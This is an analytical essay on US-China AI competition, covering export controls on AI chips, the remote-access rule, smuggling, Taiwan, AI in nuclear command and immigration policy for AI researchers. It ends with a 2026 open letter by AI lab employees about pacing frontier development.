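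These games are weak evidence about how often real governments would attack. No lives are at stake, and players may choose a dramatic move partly to see what happens. The account also relies on what facilitators noticed, with no control group. Most importantly, players are asked to take transformative AI seriously from the start, whereas real leaders might hold back because they doubt it. The games do show that people can find the case for attacking persuasive without wanting to conquer anyone.

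On this evidence, a deliberate attack to stop a superintelligence project looks unlikely, at least while governments remain unsure that superintelligence is coming. The danger would rise if an intelligence explosion became visible, and by then there might be little time to negotiate. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in Kreps and colleagues that faster progress towards AGI could improve stability by bringing clarity sooner. A shorter period of uncertainty leaves fewer occasions for panic, but also less time to build the defences and lines of communication that would make panic less dangerous.

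### Taiwan

The two countries could also go to war over AI chips. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of Nvidia's best AI processors. The United States arms the island against a Chinese invasion but has not formally promised to defend it. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

China could slow American AI without firing at the United States by cutting off Taiwan's chips. Hendrycks and Khoja say that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. But American companies would keep the chips they already had. If their stock would otherwise double every year, a project that lost all new supplies one year before completion would have half the computing power it had planned, while one that lost them four years before would have a sixteenth. An attack on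 Taiwan would therefore slow American AI most if it came long before anyone could be sure that superintelligence was near, which is also when leaders would have the least reason to risk a war over it.

AI is more likely to aggravate a conflict over Taiwan than to be its sole cause. Beijing has wanted the island since long before Taiwan made AI chips. But the chips give the United States a stronger reason to defend Taiwan, and if war began for other reasons, each side could decide that the other's data centres were worth destroying.

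### AI in nuclear command

A war over Taiwan or a data centre could become an existential catastrophe if it turned nuclear. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would bring AI into warfare faster and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, which could tempt them to hand decisions about nuclear weapons to machines. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as Dead Hand, to launch a retaliatory strike if its leaders were killed. A weaker state that feared losing its deterrent might want a similar system.

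In November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two countries rarely agree on military AI, and this agreement didn't require either side to give up anything it wanted. But it was a political statement that didn't provide for inspections or define control. A president could personally make the final decision and still rely on AI for the warning of an attack, the estimate of the enemy's intentions and the list of possible responses.

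Fear of a first strike would make that reliance more dangerous. A warning system might never miss an attack but raise a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, an alarm has about a 0.1% chance of being real. If leaders in a crisis believe the chance is one in a hundred, the same alarm would raise their estimate to about 91%. They would be much more likely to believe a false alarm, even though the system is as reliable as before.

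In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw satellite warnings of five American missiles and judged them false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. AI might have reached the same conclusion, and Rendall and colleagues accept that it could make some decisions more rational. But they note that it can reproduce its designers' biases, miss things people grasp intuitively, and be manipulated by an adversary. An officer with a few minutes to decide would have little chance of noticing these faults.

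## Do export controls on chips lower the risk or raise it?

The United States can also slow Chinese AI without sabotage or war, by restricting sales of advanced chips to China and, since November 2026, rentals of such chips to Chinese companies in other countries. Supporters think the controls keep a dangerous government from getting superintelligence. Critics think they push China into a race it might have stayed out of, and leave too much of the world's computing power under American control.

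### Why chips

To build an advanced AI system, a developer needs methods, data and computing power. Methods and finished models leak, but chips are harder to move in secret. Only a few companies can make the best ones, and a developer has to install tens of thousands of them together in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. A government can therefore limit who buys the chips, and has some chance of finding any that are smuggled.

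American export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000 either way.

A limit on total processing performance (TPP) alone would be easy to avoid, because eight chips with a TPP of 2,000 have the same raw computing power as one H100. Since October 2023 the rules have also used "performance density", which is roughly TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The main control covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and any with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, according to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor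 Equipment* (2023). A chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of about 6.7, so it is covered. If the designer spread the same performance over 700 square millimetres, the chip would escape the main control, but the buyer would pay for almost as much silicon as an H100 contains and get an eighth of its performance.

TPP leaves out memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100, but its larger and faster memory makes it better at running big models.

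### Four years of rules

The first controls, issued on 7 October 2022, covered advanced chips, computers containing them and equipment for making them. Their official purpose was to limit China's ability to build advanced military systems and commit human rights abuses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022). Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, described a broader aim. He said the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in important technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips (quoted in Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China*, 2022).

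Nvidia responded by designing chips for China that fell just below the limits. In October 2023 the US government tightened the limits to cover those chips and extended the controls to the Middle East and to companies operating abroad but headquartered in China (Reuters, *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*).

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a worldwide rule on chip exports, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares it to the Allied rationing system of the First World War. A group of countries led by the United States would have had almost unrestricted access to American chips, and countries under an American arms embargo, including China, would have had none. Dozens of other countries, including India, Israel and Poland, would have had national caps on computing power. SIA (2025),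 the chip makers' trade association, objected that the rule covered ordinary computing products and "risks undermining U.S. leadership". Its members profit from foreign sales, but several allied governments also disliked the rule.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and put nothing in its place for eighteen months. Chinese companies could not legally buy the best chips, but they could rent them in other countries. The analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. He also said that Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data centre capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

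The US government then loosened the rules on direct sales. On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, put the decision into effect on 13 January with *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). BIS had presumed it would refuse such sales, but now judges each application separately. The conditions in the Federal Register limit China to half as many units of a chip as American customers receive, and require Chinese buyers to keep unauthorised companies from using the chips remotely.

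### The rule on rented chips

BIS (2026) announced the newest rule on 15 November. Its stated purpose is to stop companies from evading existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. The rule took effect when the government published it on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, such as Russia, Iran or North Korea. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres that share work. Holland & Knight's *Controls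 In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the rule also applies when a customer from elsewhere is training models for a Chinese company.

The rule covers chips already abroad. Data centres that were serving such companies above the threshold before the rule came out have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes one exemption, for commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products to shoppers or videos to viewers. The computing power must be used only for that purpose, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. The exemption will be hard to police because Alibaba and ByteDance, which run shops and social networks, also build advanced models, and the chips they rent abroad can be used for either.

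A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use, because BIS sees a high risk that they will end up in China. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller files monthly reports. Holland & Knight list a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for companies approved in advance.

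The threshold is well suited to stopping the training of the largest models. To stay under it, a laboratory that wanted 100,000 H100s would have to rent them from at least 134 data centres that shared no work. Chips scattered like this could run models that answer customers' questions, but would be of little use for training one large model.

The courts may not uphold all of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise companies that renting out computing power was not subject to export rules. BIS also supported a bill, which Congress has not passed, that would have given it power over remote access. BIS now claims that since 2023 its rules have covered chips used mainly by Chinese renters, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calls "regulatory prestidigitation". Law firms advise the companies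 that have to comply, so they have reason to emphasise doubts, but the change in BIS's position is documented.

### How much computing power China has

By the end of 2026 China should have computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s, according to *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), an article on a German investor site that summarises reports from Euronews, ABC News and TechCrunch. The organisation 80,000 Hours estimates that China has a sixteenth as much computing power as the United States, which would put the American total at about 27 million H100s. That figure is rough, because the two estimates may not count the same chips.

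The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has estimated what shares of China's computing power come from rented and smuggled chips. The table applies those shares, as given in a Wall Street Journal report in Mint, to the total of 1.7 million.

| Source of China's AI computing power | Share | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Chips rented in other countries | 24% | 410,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 22% | 370,000 |
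| Everything else, including Chinese-made chips and legal purchases | 54% | 920,000 |

The institute is not neutral. Its researcher Tim Fist has said the new rule protects America's lead, and estimates of how much China depends on loopholes support the case for closing them. Smuggling is also hard to measure because those involved hide it.

Huawei makes the best-known Chinese AI chips. If the shares are right, Huawei and all other Chinese manufacturers supply at most 54% of China's computing power, and probably much less, since that figure includes American chips that China bought legally. Huawei has announced that its next AI chip will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, and DeepSeek reportedly intends to train its next large model on Huawei chips. Huawei would still have a lot to do to get from a finished design to hundreds of thousands of working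 chips, and American controls also keep the best chip-making machines out of China.

### Licences and shipments

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released data showing that the Trump administration had approved the shipment of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. In July an American official had described exports of the H200 as minimal. Both can be true, because a licence allows a sale but does not require one. The buyer has to place an order, the seller has to meet the licence's conditions, and the Chinese government can tell companies to buy Chinese chips.

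The estimates in the table support this reading. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so if all 900,000 H200s had arrived, they would account for almost the whole last row of the table, leaving almost nothing for Huawei's chips and years of earlier purchases. The simplest explanation is that China has not received most of the licensed chips, though some of them may be weaker models and the estimate of China's total may be too low.

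The remaining chips could still reach China. If all 900,000 were H200s, they would provide more than twice the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The cap might delay some of them, since Americans would have to buy 1.8 million H200s first, and many now prefer newer chips. But an administration that used every licence could give China more computing power through direct sales than it takes away through the rule on rentals.

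Politicians who favour strict controls have said little about this when praising the new rule. *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, quotes the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, as saying that America's most advanced chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". His statement is literally correct, because the H200 is no longer Nvidia's best chip.

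### Smuggling

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, said for years that there was no evidence that anyone was smuggling its chips to China. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips.

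*Chip-Exportkontrollen*, citing Euronews, reports that Huang blamed smuggling on a very complicated supply chain. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into machines for resale, and he said that no company could stop smuggling alone. A Democratic senator accused him of selling out his country. Huang had lobbied Trump to allow sales of high-end chips to China and had an interest in playing smuggling down, which makes his admission of it more credible.

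The United States had only eight export control officers abroad in 2025, and only one of them covered Southeast Asia. Mint reports that the number should reach 20 by the end of 2026, and could reach 65 a year later if Congress approves the money. In December 2025 an officer went to a warehouse in Southeast Asia to check a company's Nvidia servers. According to an indictment, the company showed the officer dummy machines with stickers peeled off the real ones. It had allegedly bought at least $510 million worth of servers and sent them to China.

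Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require AI chips to report their location and sellers to report diverted chips. According to Reuters, Nvidia has already built software that can show which country a chip is in. The company offers it to customers as an option but opposes making it compulsory. Location reporting might also help verify an international agreement.

The rule on rentals could increase smuggling. People in the industry told the Wall Street Journal that some smaller companies with only Chinese customers might make more money by disappearing and selling their chips into China. That would weaken American control over the chips. Some Southeast Asian operators had written contracts that let them cut off Chinese customers if American rules changed, so Washington can stop a Chinese company from using rented chips, but it can't do the same with chips smuggled to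 unknown locations in China.

### How much the controls add to the lead

China was on course to add the equivalent of about 1.3 million H100s in 2027, about half of it through remote access. Fist thinks the new rule could roughly halve that growth. China would then end 2027 with about 2.35 million H100 equivalents instead of 3 million, a 22% reduction.

If a laboratory's progress depended only on its computing power, and leading laboratories doubled the amount they used every six months, a shortfall of 22% would set China back by about two months. By the same reasoning, America's sixteenfold advantage would put China two years behind, because China would need four doublings to catch up. Most estimates put the actual gap at six to seven months.

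Chinese laboratories are evidently making up for much of the chip shortage by learning from American models and using their chips more efficiently. They also compete with individual American laboratories, each of which has only a fraction of the American total. A rule that takes away a fifth of China's chips might therefore delay it by less than two months, as long as there is a leading American laboratory to copy.

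Some signs point to a larger effect. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* relays an ABC News report that several Chinese laboratories now take a year or more between major releases instead of six months. The day after the rule took effect, a Dubai data centre company that supplies Alibaba gave up a $49 million land deal in Malaysia that it had announced days earlier. The historian Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, told the Wall Street Journal that even "half-hearted enforcement" would make this a big shift.

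The compute gap would matter more if AI systems did most of the research, because a follower that had stolen the leader's model would still have only a sixteenth as many chips to run it on. Chip controls are therefore unlikely to determine who is ahead in 2027, but they could strongly affect whether a later lead grows.

### Fewer contenders and a stronger hand

The simplest argument that export controls reduce existential risk is that they limit how many countries and companies can build superintelligence. Adding competitors usually makes a disaster more likely in Armstrong's model, and an agreement is easier to reach among a few parties than among many. The controls also apply to Russia, Iran and North Korea, which nobody expects to build frontier models soon but which might otherwise enter the competition by renting computing power.

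Export controls do little to restrain the competitors that put most of the daily pressure on safety, because those are American. The controls may even increase the number of American competitors, because data centres in Southeast Asia now need customers to replace Alibaba and ByteDance and may have to cut their prices. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company whose largest customers include ByteDance, has signed a San Francisco AI company as a customer and wants American firms to make up at least 70% of its clients by the middle of 2027.

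A longer lead might also allow more time for safety work, if the leader chose to use it for that. And the controls give the United States something to offer, because if China wants more chips, the United States could supply them in return for limits on dangerous training runs.

The United States has already used export controls in talks with China. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any business they owned at least half of. Two months later, after trade negotiations with China, it suspended the change for a year (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). It has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 (BIS, 2026, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*). This shows that the United States is willing to relax its controls after trade negotiations,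 but if it uses its leverage on trade, it will have less left for an agreement on AI.

Using export controls to bargain with China also conflicts with using them to keep the largest possible lead. The controls give Washington leverage only if it would lift them when China agreed to its terms. If American officials never intend to let China catch up, Beijing gains nothing by negotiating over chips. Supporters of controls often make both arguments, but they would have to choose between them if China made a serious offer.

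### Self-sufficiency and distrust

Critics reply that controls give China a reason to develop its own chips. A Chinese company that can buy from Nvidia has less reason to buy a worse chip from Huawei, and each order Huawei gets helps it improve its next chip. Once China could make all the chips it needed, the United States would lose its leverage and much of its ability to track how many chips China had.

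Export controls may lead China to become self-sufficient in chips sooner, and how much this matters depends largely on when superintelligence arrives. Suppose that China becomes self-sufficient in 2033 with controls and in 2036 without them. If superintelligence arrives in 2029, controls will have made China weaker in the years before it. If it arrives in 2034, China will already have a chip industry that no foreign government can restrict, which it would have lacked without controls. People who expect superintelligence soon should therefore find controls more attractive than people who expect it to take decades, even if they agree about everything else.

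Nvidia also makes the argument about self-sufficiency, and it would earn billions from the sales it recommends. The United States also has less influence than the argument implies. Beijing was subsidising its own chip industry years before 2022, and would hardly have stopped because Nvidia's chips were available. Controls may be why Huawei has sped up its schedule, but the company would have good commercial reasons to hurry anyway.

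The United States has tried to hold back Huawei as well. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" American export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). If foreign customers stay away, Huawei has less money to improve its chips. But a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington objects to China having any advanced chips, wherever they come from.

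Such distrust could cancel out the benefit of a longer lead. Under Armstrong's formula, a control helps only if it widens the gap by a larger proportion than it raises the follower's enmity. If the November rule added two months to an American lead of six and a half months, the gap would grow by about 31%. If Chinese enmity then rose from 0.5 to 0.6, an increase of 20%, American developers could be slightly more cautious than before. If it rose to 0.7, an increase of 40%, they would have to be less cautious.

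The words officials choose probably affect enmity, though nobody can measure it this precisely. Sullivan's remark about the largest possible lead implied that the United States would accept no level of Chinese progress. BIS announced the November rule under a title about "American Super Intelligence Technology", a term the administration uses for AI in general. A reader in Beijing could easily take it to mean that Washington is trying to keep superintelligence for itself. If Chinese leaders are not racing now, this belief is among the things most likely to make them start.

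Controls also reduce what China would lose if a war over Taiwan stopped production of the island's best chips, because China could not buy those chips anyway.

### Power in American hands

Controls that make a Chinese tyranny less likely could make an American one more likely. If the 410,000 H100 equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad all went to American companies, the United States would have about 21 times as much AI computing power as China, up from about 16 times. That would not give the United States a decisive advantage, but it already has most of the world's AI computing power and would gain more while its closest rival lost some.

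The November rule also gives Washington more power over third countries. A Malaysian or Brazilian company now needs American permission to buy advanced chips for a data centre in its own country, while an American company operating there does not. BIS can add more countries, and it can require an individual company to obtain a licence by sending it a letter. Neil Shah, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, said that the United States had moved from export controls "to global compute governance". Many countries would find this easier to accept if they had a say in it.

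Inside the United States, this power belongs to the executive. The January 2025 rule set tiers and quotas that companies and governments could read in advance, but under the new rule BIS officials decide case by case. Trump reversed the policy on the H200 with an announcement. A president could demand favours from Nvidia or a cloud company in return for licences. Congress has some means of resisting. It has published the licensing data and called Huang to testify, and it may pass the Chip Security Act, but so far it has not taken over licensing decisions.

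The objection that chip controls concentrate power in the United States is strongest against controls that favour American companies in friendly countries, and weaker against those that keep large training clusters away from Chinese laboratories. A rule could keep the clusters from Chinese laboratories while treating Brazilian and American buyers alike, which would concentrate less power in the United States.

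### What evidence would help

The gap between American and Chinese models in the second half of 2027 will be one test of the controls. By then the deadline for existing data centres will have passed, and models trained since then will be out. If the gap grows well beyond nine months, the controls are probably working. If it stays at six or seven months while Chinese companies lose their rented chips, computing power matters less than supporters of the controls think, or smuggling has replaced the rentals. The comparison will be misleading if American companies pause training again, as they did in 2026, or find better ways to stop distillation.

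Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use. Those records could show whether the chips were sold to new customers or disappeared. Figures for actual H200 shipments, which matter much more than the number of licences, would show whether Washington is reducing China's supply.

The claim about self-sufficiency is harder to test, because nobody can observe how China would have developed without controls. Changes in US policy allow a partial test. If Chinese companies bought fewer Huawei chips in months when they could get H200s, then American sales slow Huawei down. If they bought as many of both as they could, American sales added to China's total supply of chips.

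The best evidence that export controls increase distrust would be a change in Chinese conduct that is hard to hide, such as gathering the country's chips into one state project soon after a new American restriction. No obvious project of this kind has appeared in four years of controls, which counts against the strongest version of the critics' argument.

Observers will also be able to see whether a wider gap leads American developers to test their models for longer. If they release models just as fast, the controls will mainly have changed who is likely to win.

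## What do policies on AI researchers and immigration change?

An AI laboratory needs skilled people as well as chips, and few people know how to build the most advanced systems. Where these people live and work affects the danger of lasting control in three ways. They help a country extend its lead. When they move, they carry knowledge, including know-how nobody has written down. As long as a laboratory depends on them, they can refuse to serve a leader who misuses its AI.

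Governments mostly think about the first two. But a state that stops its researchers from leaving, for example, keeps their knowledge at home and also makes it harder for them to refuse an order.

### Where the researchers come from

The best-known count is by MacroPolo, a think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago. For its first edition, MacroPolo (2020) took a random sample of 175 papers from the 1,428 accepted at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference, and traced the careers of their 675 authors. It used the country of each author's first degree as a rough guide to origin. About 53% worked outside the country where they earned that degree, but only one in ten of those with American first degrees had left the United States.

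MacroPolo repeated the exercise with papers from NeurIPS 2022 in *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*. The table shows what changed. Most of its figures come from Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), and the 38% comes from KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

| Share of leading researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
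| First degree from China | 29% | Nearly half |
| Working or studying at US institutions | 59% | 42% |
| Working or studying at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
| Of those at US institutions, first degree from China | 27% | 38% |

In 2022, about 38% of top AI researchers at US institutions were of Chinese origin, and about 37% were of American origin.

These figures are old and count only people who publish. Companies now keep much of their best work secret, and an engineer who maintains a huge training run may never write a conference paper.

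### Who stays and who goes home

Exactly 100 people in the 2019 sample had first degrees from China and worked or studied at US institutions. Matt Sheehan, who co-wrote the original study, and Sophie Zhuang looked them up again in 2025 for the Carnegie Endowment. They found 87 still at US institutions, ten at Chinese ones and three elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

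With a sample of 100, the true share could plausibly be between 79% and 92%. Even the lower figure would be high after six years of visa delays, a pandemic and growing hostility between the two governments. The share is close to the older rate. Nine out of ten Chinese nationals who had completed American doctorates by 2018 stayed for at least five years, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

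A study of the Chinese company DeepSeek seems to show the opposite. In *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) examined the careers of the 223 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's first five technical papers. Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covers seven papers and 356 researchers. Of the 271 whose employers and universities they could trace, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China, and people who had spent longer in the United States were no more likely to stay there.

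The two studies are compatible because they start from different groups. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers go to the United States, 900 stay and 100 return to work for Chinese companies. A survey of those companies' employees would include the 100 who returned but none of the 900 who stayed. The DeepSeek study therefore cannot show how often Chinese researchers leave the United States, but it does show that a leading Chinese laboratory can recruit most of its staff from people who have never studied or worked abroad.

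The Hoover study also found that the 80 authors with American experience were the most accomplished group, with an average of 4,108 citations. American training may have made them better, or the best students may have been the ones who went.

The United States may be losing potential newcomers more than established researchers. Sheehan and Zhuang note that more Chinese researchers were choosing to stay in China by 2022, though they call the data limited. A decade ago, China had few places to work on the most advanced AI. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot now offer that work in the researchers' own language.

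### What Washington has done

The H-1B visa lets American employers hire skilled foreigners. In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new petitions, which had cost $2,000 to $5,000 to file, according to *California schools back off from hiring foreign teachers over visa fee uncertainty* (Davies and Mochernak, 2026). The payment mainly affected people hired from abroad. Foreign students who finished an American degree and moved to an H-1B without leaving the country could often avoid it, as Hindustan Times' *Trump’s $100,000 H-1B fee blocked again* explains.

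Nobody currently has to pay the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas. CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026) reported that Judge Leo Sorokin voided it in June 2026 in a case brought by 20 states. In September, Trump extended the fee until 21 September 2027. Twelve days later, a California judge barred the immigration agencies from enforcing it unless they went through the normal rulemaking process.

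The government has appealed both rulings and says it will collect the money if it wins, according to Business Today's *H 1B $100,000 fee update US approves petitions without payment*. It has also proposed a separate fee of $103,265 for petitions that count towards the annual limit on H-1B visas, according to National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee*. That fee is not in force.

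Such a fee would equal a tenth of a year's salary for a researcher whom a company pays $1 million a year, but more than a year's salary for a postdoctoral researcher whom a university pays $70,000. The original fee could therefore move foreign talent from universities to the richest AI companies, which would concentrate expertise further. Even a blocked fee can deter employers. Davies and Mochernak found that in November, California schools were reluctant to hire from abroad because they did not know whether they would have to pay the fee.

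Limits on students could matter more in the long run, because most Chinese researchers in the United States first came to study. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to Chinese graduate students linked to institutions that it says support China's military. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students who had ties to the Communist Party or studied in critical fields. Three months later President Trump spoke of welcoming 600,000 Chinese students.

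A rule published in July 2026 would have required all foreign students to get an extension to stay longer than four years, which is less time than many doctorates take. Judge Dennis Saylor struck it down on 16 November. He found that the government was trying to discourage foreign students' education, which Congress had meant to encourage, according to Hindustan Times' *Foreign students, journalists get relief*.

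Courts have so far stopped the two broadest measures, but a student choosing between Beijing and Pittsburgh still has to guess what the rules will be in five years.

### How Beijing holds on to its own

China also recruits from abroad. Since October 2025, its K visa has let young foreign scientists and engineers come without a job offer from a Chinese employer. Beijing's other measures are meant to keep people from leaving.

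For years, China has required nuclear scientists and university researchers whose work is most sensitive to get permission to travel abroad. In 2026 the government extended this requirement to leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. By September it was telling some founders and executives that their spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Officials had become more worried about losing technology and talent after Meta bought Manus, an AI company with Chinese roots, for $2 billion. Beijing ordered Meta to undo the deal.

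Rules in force since 15 September also let the authorities stop citizens from leaving China if they endanger "industrial or technological security" or break the rules on technology exports. Officials could define such offences vaguely, the political scientist Chong Ja Ian told AFP, according to The New Indian Express's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). A month later, China proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them in AI, to its export control list. Companies have to register exports of those technologies even before the list becomes final, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). These additions would create more ways for an engineer to break an export rule and lose the right to leave.

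These measures do not show that Beijing is racing to AGI, and neither does its earlier advice to AI leaders to avoid the United States. The measures may also backfire, because a Chinese researcher in California who is thinking of going home now has to consider that she, and perhaps her family, might not be able to leave China again.

### Recruitment or suspicion

People who want tighter limits point to Chinese AI leaders who learned their skills from Americans. A survey of these leaders, described by the Washington Times (2025), included Wang Zhongyuan, who runs the state-controlled Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and once worked for Facebook and Microsoft Research Asia. But his case also shows that visa limits can do little, because Microsoft Research Asia has its main laboratory in Beijing.

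The best example for this side is Yang Zhilin, one of the ten people in Carnegie's sample who returned to China. He earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models.

But if the United States had turned away all 100 people in that sample, it would have lost 87 researchers in order to deny American training to ten. That would have helped the American lead only if the training of each of the ten was worth more to China than about nine researchers were worth to American institutions. This comparison also leaves out what the 87 might have done for Chinese laboratories if they had never left. Yang may well be worth nine ordinary researchers to China, but most of the others probably are not, and a consular officer cannot tell which student will found a company.

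The Hoover Institution warns that restricting visas for Chinese students could speed up China's training of researchers and reduce American influence. Recruiting researchers can widen a lead without threatening anyone, so it is less likely than chip controls to raise the enmity that makes a race more dangerous in Armstrong's model. But it also gathers more of the world's expertise in a few American companies. Of the 41 people in Carnegie's sample who work for American companies, more than half work at seven very large companies.

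Espionage is a separate problem from recruitment. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI computers to benefit China. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that Google, OpenAI and others were screening staff and recruits more strictly because of Chinese spying.

Screening everyone for a rare offence produces many false suspects. If ten of a company's 5,000 employees are passing on secrets, a check that flags 80% of the guilty and 2% of the innocent will flag eight spies and about 100 honest people. Checking only staff of Chinese origin would produce fewer false suspects, but would miss anyone else whom a foreign service had bribed or blackmailed.

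This suspicion harms honest people. Sheehan and Zhuang recall a series of prominent US prosecutions of Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government. Some Chinese engineers said customs officers had confiscated and searched their devices. Driving such people out would give China the expertise that the screening was meant to protect.

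Restricting access to a company's most sensitive files and logging who copies them seem a better defence because these measures apply to everyone. They still don't protect what people know. ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes an analyst who expects elite researchers to keep moving between countries while students and mid-career engineers move less. He said "the tacit layer", the know-how people pick up by working together, would stop moving. That would slow whichever side is behind. It would also make it harder for each side to know what the other is doing, and for careful habits to spread.

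### When AI does the research

If AI systems take over research, where the best human researchers live may matter less. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though Anthropic used its own models to rate this. The same month, OpenAI said it had an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that take a skilled person a few days. People still set its priorities, and more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully needed human help.

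On these figures, people are still the main constraint. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their old speed, research would go only about 35% faster. Each researcher would become more valuable because she would get more done. If AI did 99% of the work, research would go a hundred times faster, and a country could manage with far fewer researchers as long as it had the chips to run the AI.

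So talent may matter more for a while before it matters less. A student who starts an American doctorate in 2027 will finish in about 2032. If AI does most research by then, student visas will have had little effect on which country leads in AI, but keeping today's experts could have a large effect. Someone who expects slower progress should give student visas much more weight.

### Can staff restrain their leaders?

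Employees have changed what AI companies do in the past. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse, but other companies took over the work. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit. He was back within days, so the employees had used their power to undo the board's attempt to restrain him.

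On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, counted over 1,200 signatures a day later, and the programmer Simon Willison counted 1,324 within the week.

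The signers wanted society to have "the option to buy time" (quoted by the blogger Manton Reece, 2026), but they did not call for an immediate slowdown, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), their difficulty was that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone, as in the models of racing.

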